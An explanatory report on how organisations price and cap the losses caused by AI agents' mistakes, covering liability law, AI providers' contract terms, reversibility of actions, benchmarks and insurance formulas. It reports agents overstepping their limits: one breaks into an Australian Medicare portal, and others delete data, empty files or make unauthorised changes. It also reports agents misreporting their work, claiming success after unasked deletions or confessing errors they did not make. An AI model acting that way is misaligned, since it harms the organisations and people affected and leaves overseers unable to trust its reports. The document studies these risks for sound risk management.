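# Pricing the tolerable loss from AI agents' mistakes in organisations

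## Agents' mistakes and who pays for them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools that change outside systems, such as databases or payment systems. Organisations now let agents issue refunds, update records, run code and pay suppliers. Some of these actions go wrong, and in most cases the organisation that runs the agent pays. A permission sets what an agent may do, on which systems, up to what amount, and whether a person must approve it. Granting a permission therefore means accepting some loss. A shop that lets an agent refund up to $200 without approval will at some point refund $200 to a customer it owed nothing. The shop accepted that loss when it set the permission, even if nobody calculated the yearly total of such refunds.

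The tolerable loss is the agent-caused loss that an organisation decides in advance to bear. It consists of an expected yearly amount and a ceiling for any one incident. Both actuaries and the engineers who plan for computer failures have long dealt with a version of this problem, and much of what they do applies to agents. Insurers have begun to sell policies for AI mistakes, and the wording and prices of those policies are evidence of which losses a company will take on with its own money at stake. The mistakes considered here are those that agents make using access they were given or found. Deliberate attacks are relevant only where a policy treats them the same as mistakes.

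### Wrong answers and wrong actions

Many AI mistakes don't involve an agent. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, separates information risk from action risk. Information risk comes from the information a system gives people. If a model gives the wrong tax deadline, the loss happens only if somebody believes it and files late. Action risk comes from what the system does itself. If an agent files the return with the wrong figures, the loss can happen without anyone acting on the error. Zhu bases this distinction on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's characterisation of agents by their ability to make lasting changes outside themselves.

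Zhu's scale of AI systems starts with assistants that draft text or code and can do nothing further with it. Next are copilots that can call other software and prepare an action, though a person approves anything material. The third level is agents that browse, buy, edit files and write to outsiders on their own. The fourth is groups of agents that hand one another parts of a task, and the highest is agents that control machinery, vehicles or buildings. Some risky software falls outside the scale. A fixed script that moves invoices between systems can do real damage without being AI, and a model that scores loan applications is an AI system but counts as an agent only if it also triggers the approval or refusal.

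The same model can sit at several of these levels, so Zhu wants insurers to look first at the authority an organisation has delegated, the approvals it requires and the systems it lets the agent modify. A model that drafts emails under supervision presents a modest risk. Once it has access to the payments system, it can cause more losses, and larger ones. Zhu has almost no claims data to support this, since hardly any exist for agents, but it is hard to dispute that wider access increases the risk, because an agent can't send money to the wrong account unless it can make payments.

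The distinction is weakest at the approval step, because approval keeps a mistake on the information side only if the approver actually reads the request. Someone who clears three hundred agent requests in an afternoon is not really reviewing them, and an organisation that counts those requests as supervised will underestimate its losses.

### First-party and third-party losses

A loss from an agent's mistake is first-party if it falls on the organisation that runs the agent, and third-party if it falls on somebody else, who may then claim against the organisation.

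Deleted data is the plainest case of a first-party loss. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, Li reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Li describes the deletion as immediate and irreversible, and adds that it was not easy to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. In a company, the cost of a deletion like this is the staff time spent rebuilding the records plus the business lost in the meantime. If the records belonged to customers, the cost also includes their claims.

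A wrong payment also starts as a first-party loss. If an agent pays an invoice twice or pays the wrong supplier, the organisation loses the money unless the bank or the recipient returns it.

Runaway usage charges are easier to overlook. AI providers commonly bill by usage, so an agent that retries a failed step all weekend can run up a large bill without changing anything. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its Claude models, make the customer responsible for all fees its account incurs. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes fees non-refundable except where the law or the agreement provides otherwise.

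The typical third-party loss is a broken promise to a customer. In a hypothetical example from Li, an AI agent authorised to write for a claims adjuster mixes up messages in a shared inbox and sends a legally binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. The insurer can correct its own records within minutes, but the claimant still has the offer.

### Putting numbers on a loss

The vocabulary for sizing such losses comes from insurance. Expected loss is the probability of each possible loss multiplied by its size, added up over a period. In an invented example, a shop's agent makes 40 wrong refunds a year at an average of $50, which costs $2,000. There is also a 1-in-100 chance each year of one large incident, such as a wiped order database, that would cost $300,000. The shop's expected loss is $2,000 plus 1% of $300,000, or $5,000 a year.

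The shop loses $2,000 in 99 years out of 100 and $302,000 in the other one, so its average loss of $5,000 a year doesn't describe any actual year. Tail loss means the rare, very large losses, and a common measure of it, CVaR95, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Of the shop's worst five years in a hundred, four cost $2,000 and one costs $302,000, so its CVaR95 is $62,000. That is still far less than the shop would have to cover in the bad year, so a tolerable loss needs a limit for any one incident as well as a yearly average.

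Suppose the shop buys insurance for a premium of $4,000 a year. The retention, the part of a loss the shop pays before the insurer pays anything, is $10,000 per incident. The limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $250,000. Each of the 40 wrong refunds falls below the retention, so the shop still pays for them. If the agent wipes the database, the shop pays the first $10,000, the insurer pays the next $250,000, and the shop pays the last $40,000 because it is above the limit.

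The insurer expects to pay out an average of $2,500 a year, which is 1% of $250,000. The other $1,500 of the premium, called the loading, covers the insurer's costs, capital and uncertainty. On average, the shop is therefore $1,500 a year worse off with the policy than without it. In return, a bad year costs it $50,000 plus the usual refunds and the premium, rather than an amount that might close it down. This assumes that the policy covers the loss. Under an exclusion, the insurer doesn't cover a particular kind of loss at all. If this policy excludes lost data, the insurer pays nothing and the shop bears the full $300,000.

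### Legal responsibility for what an agent does

Without insurance, the law and the organisation's contracts determine who bears a loss. Li sees no serious dispute about the legal principle that an agent's acts count as its owner's. Agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction. Li cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who reason that because AI agents have no intentions, responsibility falls on their principals, the people or companies on whose behalf they act.

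The best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal and concerns a chatbot that could only give information. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that a traveller could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after flying. Another page of the airline's website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

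Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and because Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and tribunal fees.

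The decision applies less widely than its fame suggests. It came from a small-claims tribunal and was based on carelessness, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have had more to argue in its defence. Air Canada also tried to rely on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never produced the relevant part, so Rivers did not decide whether well-drafted terms could have left the loss with the passenger. The sum was small only because one person claimed. A chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, and a thousand passengers with Moffatt's claim would have cost the airline C$650,880.

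Under the California Civil Code's *Section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added the section. It took effect on 1 January 2026 under the usual rule for Californian bills, which GovBuddy's *AB 316* page restates.

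The defendant can still raise other defences, such as disputing causation or foreseeability, or bringing evidence that someone else shared the fault, so a retailer may point to the company that built its agent. The section creates no new duty. The claimant has to make out a case under existing law, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* analysis summarises as a duty of ordinary care in managing one's property or person. The Californian labour federation backed the bill, and the state's Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it. Under the section, an organisation that gives its agent more freedom does not shift any of the blame onto the agent.

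The vendor may also bear some of the liability. Li reports that in July 2024 a district court in California let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, reasoning that the employer and Workday could both be directly liable. The case became a nationwide collective action in May 2025, but no court had found Workday liable when Li described the case.

The European Union has gone further in making software companies pay, but for a narrower set of harms. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant has shown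 that it is likely, though the defendant may rebut the presumption. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* dossier.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive. They can claim for death or injury, damage to property (unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes) and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A company whose agent wipes its order records cannot claim under these rules. The rules would not have helped Moffatt either, whose loss was an overpaid fare.

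A company that deploys an agent may, however, be among the defendants. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use or markets one under their own name. The definition also covers anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. An organisation that builds its own agent around a bought model could well count as a manufacturer, though no court has yet ruled on this. The maker of a defective component can be jointly liable with the manufacturer, and neither can use a contract to reduce what it owes the injured person. National law determines how the companies then divide the compensation between them.

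### What the AI providers accept

Most organisations rent the model behind their agent from a provider, whose standard terms leave them little to recover after a loss. The "agentic features" section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, version of 13 November) leaves the customer to decide what access and authority the agent gets, and makes the customer responsible for what the agent then does. The customer must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. The customer is responsible for transactions too, and is to take up any error it finds promptly with the bank or payment company. Anthropic's terms are more general but have much the same effect, making the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for judging where outputs need human review.

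Anthropic and OpenAI also limit what they would owe if a claim succeeded. The limits matter most for consequential loss, which is indirect harm such as the orders a shop misses while its database is down. Anthropic excludes consequential and indirect damages, including lost profits, revenue and data, and caps any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's agreement of May 2025 has a similar exclusion and the same cap. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, a page that tracks changes to such documents, shows both still in place in the version dated 1 January 2026.

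If the invented shop had paid $6,000 in fees over the year, it could recover at most $6,000 of its $300,000 loss, and only after showing that the provider had broken the contract. That is not easy to show, because Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or free of error, while OpenAI's main warranty in the May 2025 agreement is that its services will match their documentation.

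OpenAI's limits have exceptions. Neither the exclusion nor the cap protects a party that was grossly negligent or acted wilfully, and OpenAI can owe indirect damages if it breaches its own security measures or its duty of confidentiality. The cap also does not cover the customer's payment obligations, so the liability clause does not limit the customer's bill if usage gets out of control.

The providers do offer real protection against intellectual-property claims. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated kind of claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both indemnify business customers, outside the cap, when a third party alleges that a model's output infringes its rights. Google Cloud also describes its indemnities for generative AI as cover for third-party intellectual-property claims. A copyright suit over generated text is a real cost, but it belongs to information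 risk. None of these indemnities covers the loss when an agent wipes a database or promises a refund.

Even the copyright protection is poorly suited to agents. OpenAI's output indemnity does not apply where the customer combined the output with products that OpenAI did not provide. An agent is nearly always a model connected to another company's tools, so a literal reading of this exception could exclude most agents. Anthropic's exception is narrower because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

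Customers also indemnify their AI providers. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer must defend OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's applications. If a company's agent harms someone who then sues both the company and OpenAI, the company may have to pay OpenAI's lawyers as well as its own. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower and covers claims about data the customer supplied or about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

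Preview features come with the least protection. OpenAI offers no indemnity for beta services and, in the May 2025 agreement, accepts no liability for them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* likewise exclude indemnity, and they cap Anthropic's liability at the lesser of $1,000 or 12 months' fees. A team that tries a beta agent feature on live systems therefore bears nearly all of any loss itself.

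## Actions that cannot be restored from a backup

A backup can return an organisation's own data to an earlier state, but it can't retrieve an email from somebody else's inbox or release the organisation from an order it has placed. Before deciding how much loss to bear from a type of action, an organisation needs to know who could undo it, what that would cost, how long it can be undone, and whether anyone will rely on the result before then.

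### What makes an action reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever the agent acts for must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log, which records what happened, may meet the first condition without meeting the others.

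These conditions leave out cost, which can also make an action irreversible in practice. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. Time matters because of detection lag, the interval between a mistake and its discovery. If a recycle bin empties after 30 days and nobody misses a deleted file until day 40, the organisation has lost it.

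An action is reversible if the organisation can restore the earlier state on its own authority, at a cost it accepts, before the chance to do so expires and before an outsider relies on the result. The following cases show how an action can pass some of these tests and fail others.

| Action | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it | Time available | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent to the wrong person | Nobody, once the recipient has read it | A correction is cheap but removes nothing | Any delay before sending | Starts when the recipient reads it |
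| Refund the customer has spent | The customer, or a court | Often more than the refund | Until the deadline for a legal claim | The money is gone |
| Price published too low | The organisation, for future buyers | The shortfall on orders it honours | Until the first order | Everyone who has ordered |
| Disclosed medical record | Nobody | Notices and claims, with no restoration | None | Starts with the first reader |
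| Signed order | The supplier, or the organisation if the contract lets it cancel | Often a cancellation fee | Until the right to cancel ends | The supplier may have bought materials |
| Deleted file still in a recycle bin | The organisation | A few minutes of work | Until the bin empties | Usually none |

Only the deleted file passes every test. Money is replaceable, but the organisation needs the customer's cooperation to recover the refund, and few companies would sue over $50. A shop can correct the published price on its website in seconds for new customers, but it may still owe the lower price to those who have already ordered, depending on its terms and the local law of contract.

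Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for reversing agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation's control are harder to undo (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*).

Waghmare and Sufi place "compensable" actions between those that can be fully restored and those that can't be restored at all. After a compensable action, a further step can bring about an acceptable equivalent of the original state at a limited and known cost. They suggest letting an agent take these actions within a pre-approved budget. A hotel booking with a $40 cancellation fee belongs in this class. The organisation can't get the fee back, but it knows the amount before the agent books.

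### Holds, drafts and isolated copies

Some mechanisms keep an action from reaching the outside world until a check is complete. The simplest is delayed execution, in which software accepts the agent's instruction but waits before carrying it out. If a person or program cancels the instruction during the wait, nothing needs to be restored.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer of this kind between an agent and its tools. When an agent books a trip, Atomix lets it reserve the hotel at once, because the reservation can be cancelled, but holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded. The researchers tested the hold in 500 trials in which the task failed, from causes such as failed tool calls and timeouts, and the email should not have gone out. Atomix sent no emails. A system that only compensated afterwards sent 400, and one that restored a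 saved checkpoint and ran the steps again sent 200. Two older designs also sent none once the researchers had set them up to hold email, so the result came from the hold rather than from anything specific to Atomix.

A hold works only if the action is labelled correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled the email as something other than irreversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500. Something must also detect the mistake before the wait ends. The failures in this experiment were technical ones that software can detect. If an agent completes its task without a technical failure but promises a customer the wrong refund, the email goes out on schedule unless a separate check examines its content.

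An agent can draft an email, order or database change for a person to check and release. CJ Combs, a consultant whom IT Brew interviewed, gave a scheduling agent a confirmation step after recognising that it might book meetings with the wrong people. For a cleaning company, Combs had new records go into a temporary store, where an employee could reverse a mistaken overwrite. A draft has no outside effect until it is released, but checking it takes the reviewer's time, and the reviewer can miss mistakes.

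Relying on the agent to ask for confirmation is a poor safeguard. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions began with archiving a limited set of items and went on to large-scale deletion. The model deleted the items without asking and reported success. In another test, Google's Gemini 3 Flash published an internal analysis because the instructions included that step.

Placing the check in the surrounding software seems to work better. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examined agents that had done correct work and were then falsely accused of an error. Some reversed or deleted the good work, so an agent's undo command is another action that can go wrong. When the software blocked these changes until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time, over-correction fell by about 72%. The agents still often confessed to errors they hadn't made, but they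 did less damage.

An agent can make real changes to an isolated copy, and the organisation adopts them only after checking them. Programmers do this with branches, which are parallel versions of the code. SE-ML's *Rollback & Reversibility* advises saving a checkpoint after each verified unit of work, because later changes build on earlier ones. If an agent renames a function and then updates the 12 places that use it, undoing only the rename breaks all 12.

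Discarding an isolated copy removes everything the agent did inside it, but doesn't undo any email the agent sent or payment it made while working there. Once the organisation has adopted the changes and people have started to build on them, restoring the old version can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi tested four cases in which a colleague had edited one paragraph of a file after the agent edited another. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's edit in all four, while a merging procedure removed only the agent's edit. Where both had changed the same line, the procedure stopped and left the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more later work restoring can destroy.

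### Compensating transactions

Once an action has reached the outside world, an organisation can only offset it with a second action, called a compensating transaction. Cancelling a flight, for example, compensates for booking it. The idea comes from databases, where a "saga" breaks a long transaction into small steps, each with its own compensating step.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adapts sagas to agents. The software logs every tool call. If a call fails, the software retries it and then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones, and calls the compensating action for each completed step, filling in details such as a booking reference.

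Two designs from other groups rely more on a language model. As *POLAR* (2026) describes them, SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it builds the workflow, while STRATUS has a separate undo agent that records the system's actions and reverses them. Perera and colleagues object that a model may choose the wrong compensating action or give it the wrong inputs. A fixed list that pairs each action with its compensating action avoids that risk, but someone has to write the list.

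Compensation restores a balance or a booking status, but it leaves fees, two entries on a bank statement and whatever the other party did or learned in between. If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That is reasonable for a search but wrong for an email, which has no compensating action because nobody can unsend it. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this default is a simplification. Waghmare and Sufi treat any unrecognised tool as irreversible until someone shows otherwise, which is safer for an organisation with a loss limit to keep.

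### How well agents recover

Experiments show large gains from rollback inside a controlled workspace. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) saved the agent's working context and files at every step, so that it could return to an earlier point with a note on what had gone wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, each with several requirements, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% when it could only carry on and 87.8% when it could rewind. They also restarted 50 failed runs from the point of failure, and 8% succeeded when the agent carried on, compared with 30% when it rewound.

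In one task, the agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately faulty test files it was supposed to preserve. An agent without rewind made new faulty files, but they didn't match the originals. With rewind, the agent went back to just before the error, kept its earlier repairs and finished the job.

Two conditions in this experiment make the results look better than a company should expect. After each submission, the test software told the agent the first requirement it had failed, whereas a company rarely learns of a wrong payment so quickly. AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, and Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

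In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) focused on changes to outside systems, using simulated versions of services such as payments, customer records and messaging. Their main test was a lost acknowledgement, in which a payment went through but the confirmation never reached the agent, so the agent had to work out whether to pay again. They ran each trial twice, with and without the fault, to separate agents that couldn't do the task from agents that couldn't recover.

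Across 2,880 such pairs, two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault. When the fault occurred, they recovered in 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. With simple retrying, they duplicated an outside action in 53% of trials. Newer commercial models did no better with simple retrying. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, recovered in about 21% of cases.

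The remedy depended mostly on the services receiving the agents' requests. An idempotency key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. When Sah and colleagues gave every simulated service this ability, the two commercial models recovered in 97% of cases and duplicated nothing. When only some services recognised the keys, the models recovered in 33% of cases. The final test set had only 12 workflows, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other businesses. Still, a company choosing a payment provider for its agent should probably care more about duplicate detection than about which model the agent uses.

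Recovery in daily use looks worse than in the laboratory. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in agent products. The run recovered fully in 19 reports, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Rollback succeeded fully in one of the 15 reports involving it. These are not failure rates, because people mostly file reports when something breaks. More tellingly, none of the 38 products for practical use could compensate for an agent's completed actions in outside systems. An organisation that wants compensating transactions will probably have to build them itself for now.

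### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined 998,481 tool calls by agents belonging to Anthropic's business customers. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

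The 0.8% figure is rough. Anthropic's model Claude labelled each call in isolation, so it could have missed a series of calls that each look harmless but together have an irreversible result. The sample mixes real work with tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job. An agent that handles refunds or orders would surely have a higher share of irreversible calls. The data also date from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents' work has expanded since.

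The irreversible share is much higher among tools than among calls. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 115 of 536 agent tools irreversible, or 21%. Among the 203 tools that change anything, the share was 57%. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, about half of the 148 ratings matched the draft and most of the others were more severe. Agents evidently have access to many irreversible tools but seldom call them.

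Even at 0.8% of tool calls, irreversible actions can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a company's agent makes 100,000 tool calls a year, of which 800 are irreversible, and 1% of calls of either kind are mistakes. If the 992 reversible mistakes cost $20 each in staff time, they cost $19,840 in total. If the eight irreversible ones cost an average of $10,000, they cost $80,000, or 80% of the expected loss. With equal error rates, irreversible calls account for more than half of the loss whenever an irreversible mistake costs over 124 times as much as a reversible one.

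### Disclosure has no recovery point

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way into the portal, which belongs to Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

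OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

Restoring a backup from 18 June would have removed the test file but not undone the disclosure of material the agent had already read. A recovery point objective, the amount of recent work an organisation is prepared to lose, does not apply to a disclosure, because restoring an earlier copy of the server does not make the information private again. A recovery time objective, the longest acceptable outage, does not help either, because the portal never went down.

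The Services Australia case also shows that read-only access can do harm. *Revisable by Design* holds that an action that changes nothing in the outside world never needs rolling back, but in this case most of the harm came from the reading itself.

The delay in notification made matters worse. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past runs, but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Until then, somebody else could have exploited the same flaw, and notifying faster in future can't recover the lost time. The government made the breach public later that month (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained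 that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

An organisation can reduce reversible loss by backing up its data more often and restoring it faster. It has to cap irreversible loss before the agent acts, because spending on recovery afterwards won't reduce it. For payments, that means limiting the total an agent can send before somebody would notice an error. A $200 cap on each refund is not enough, since the agent can repeat the mistake. For disclosure, the practical ceiling is the number and sensitivity of the records the agent can reach. That has to include records the agent might find a way to access as well as those it was given access to. A limit on granted access alone would not have stopped the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

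## Estimating how often agents fail and what it costs

To decide how much agent-caused loss to bear each year, an organisation needs an estimate of what its agents' mistakes will probably cost. For each type of action, the estimate multiplies four numbers:

Expected loss = N × p × (1 − c) × s

N is the number of times a year the agent takes the action, and p is the probability that it gets the action wrong. c is the share of errors that a person or program catches in time, and s is the average cost of an error that gets through.

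The invented shop's agent might handle 20,000 refund requests a year and get 1% of them wrong, which makes 200 errors. A check that stops 80% of these before the money leaves would let through the 40 wrong refunds, which cost $50 each, or $2,000 a year. If the check stopped only 60%, the loss would double even though the agent made no more errors. The formula leaves out the staff time spent on the errors that the check stops.

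The shop can count actions from its logs. It can estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample of refunds, and the catch rate by planting known errors and seeing how many the check stops. If it finds five errors in a sample of 500 refunds, its best estimate of the error rate is 1%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, which puts the yearly loss between about $660 and $4,600. The shop should also estimate small and large refunds separately, because averages can mislead if the check catches most $20 errors but misses most $400 ones.

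Sampling doesn't work for rare disasters. If the agent runs 2,000 database jobs a year and has a 1-in-100 chance each year of wiping the order database, it wipes the database about once in 200,000 jobs. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, the shop would need to see about 600,000 jobs in a row without a wipe, which would take 300 years. The shop therefore has to assume a frequency for a loss like this.

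### Benchmark failures and real losses

Researchers publish failure rates for agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. These rates are poor substitutes for p because many failures cost nothing and some completed tasks cause damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured success and damage separately. It gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change an agent made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Nearly two-thirds of the failed runs contained no unauthorised change, so in an office their main cost would be the time an employee spends doing the task instead. Of the successful runs, 12.8% contained an unauthorised change. For example, an agent asked to move a meeting might also send new invitations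 to outside partners without permission.

Deliberately ambiguous requests account for much of the 12.8%. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. In one ambiguous task, the user asked the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but two of her emails fitted the description. The agent should have asked which one, and any change it made before asking counted as a violation. The benchmark counts breaches of authorisation rather than harm, so an unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong customer.

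The success rate was a poor guide to which model would do less damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek in 23.9%. Newer models have since replaced both, but a company comparing their successors would still need both the success rate and the rate of unauthorised changes.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap among coding agents, which completed 95% of tasks correctly but only 37% without causing the harm the test looked for. In one task, the user wanted a program that merged two files and could run repeatedly without merging the same material twice. The agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change.

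Chen and colleagues altered ordinary tasks until an agent completed them harmfully, collected 1,046 such cases and kept the 150 that scored best for quality. Their benchmark shows that an agent can complete a task and still do harm, but because of how the cases were selected, it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary work. A company therefore can't infer from it that more than half of its own coding tasks will do damage.

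Some benchmark results also reflect faults in the test. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found contradictory scoring, tasks that left out legitimate ways of finishing, and quirks in the simulated environment that produced accidental successes. A published failure rate can help a company choose which agents to try, but the company needs to measure p on its own tasks, counting only errors that would cause it a loss.

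### Pricing an agent from its action log

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called trace-economic underwriting for turning an agent's logs into an insurance price. A trace is the log of an agent's actions on a task, and underwriting is how an insurer assesses and prices a risk. The method prices the risk for one customer, task and trace at a time, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial one.

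Software sorts each action in the log into a class, such as reading, writing, messaging, paying or deleting. Fixed rules, rather than a language model's judgement, then give the action a risk score r:

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

The multiplier α is the action's irreversibility, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the brackets, β stands for how much the action could affect, γ for uncertainty about the right action, δ for the action's position in the task, and ε for how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The weights w₁ to w₄ depend on the type of work. The logistic function, σ, converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

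By default, α is 0 for reading, 0.10 for editing a file whose earlier versions are saved, and 0.70 for a deletion that someone can restore. It is 0.80 for an external email, 0.90 for a completed payment and 1.00 for a permanent deletion. All the other factors are multiplied by α, so an action with an α of 0 scores 0 no matter how much it affects.

This scale suits files and payments but not disclosure. An agent scores 0 for reading records it should never have seen, though such reading did most of the harm in the Medicare portal case. Xu and colleagues checked their loss categories against 10,037 public security incidents, and 93.1% of them exposed private data or secrets. An organisation using the scale would need a separate score for what an agent can read.

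The next step combines the action scores into a score R for the whole trace:

R = 0.6 × (average r) + 0.4 × (average of the highest fifth of r)

The second term keeps a long run of harmless steps from hiding one dangerous action. The logistic function then turns R into the probability of a claim:

p = σ(6R − 3)

This p is the probability of a claim on the whole task, whereas the p in the four-number estimate applies to a single action. It is 4.7% when R is 0 and 50% when R is 0.5. The 6 and the 3 are starting values that an insurer would adjust for each type of work. The expected payout, L, also depends on the terms of the policy:

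L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the limit. The insurer subtracts the deductible from the loss, caps the result at the limit and averages over the possible losses, which is what E means. It then reduces the amount by the share the customer keeps, ρ, and by a factor v for how well the log supports blaming the agent. The premium adds a charge for tail loss:

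Premium = (1 + θ) × L + λ × CVaR95

The loading θ is a percentage of the expected payout, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for each dollar of CVaR95.

In a worked example, a coding agent has to fix how a program reads dates and then convert a live database. Of its ten actions, eight only read or test and score 0. Editing the program scores 0.081. Converting the database scores 0.621, because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. The average is 0.070, R is 0.290, and the probability of a claim is 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and CVaR95 is about $18,327. If θ is 5%, λ is 0.3 and administration costs $50, the premium is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss.

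The example counts only the database conversion as the highest fifth of the scores, but a fifth of ten actions is two. The two highest scores average 0.351, and using that average lowers the probability of a claim to 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800. A small choice in the formula can therefore change the estimate by about 40%.

The charge for tail loss strongly affects whether premiums cover the insurer's claims and administration. In a simulation, they did so in a few per cent of periods without the charge, 23.8% with λ at 0.3, and 79.8% with λ at 1.0. However, fewer customers bought the policy when λ was raised to 1.0.

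Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and bounded permissions. They show that the number of comparable traces an insurer needs grows with the number of features it must track in the log. An agent that only issues refunds has few features to track. A general-purpose assistant has no natural limit on what its log might contain, so they don't consider it insurable by itself.

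### How well the method performed

No insurer has a large file of claims against agents, so every dollar figure in these tests depends on assumed losses.

| Result | Agents' actions | Dollar losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average pricing error falls from $17,700 to $569 | Simulated | Assumed |
| Reviewer accepts 295 of 300 labels unchanged | Real coding logs | Assumed |
| Failure prediction has an AUC of 0.637 | Real coding logs | None involved |
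| Intervention cuts CVaR95 by 72% | Real coding logs | Assumed, as is the effect of intervening |

In their simulation, Xu and colleagues assume that a claim averages $501,000 in financial work, $24,300 in coding and $4,100 in document work. To check whether these amounts were plausible, they compared them with 31 public events, from the small award against Air Canada to the $460 million the trading firm Knight Capital lost through faulty software. They say the results are useful for comparing policies, but that insurers shouldn't use them as final rates.

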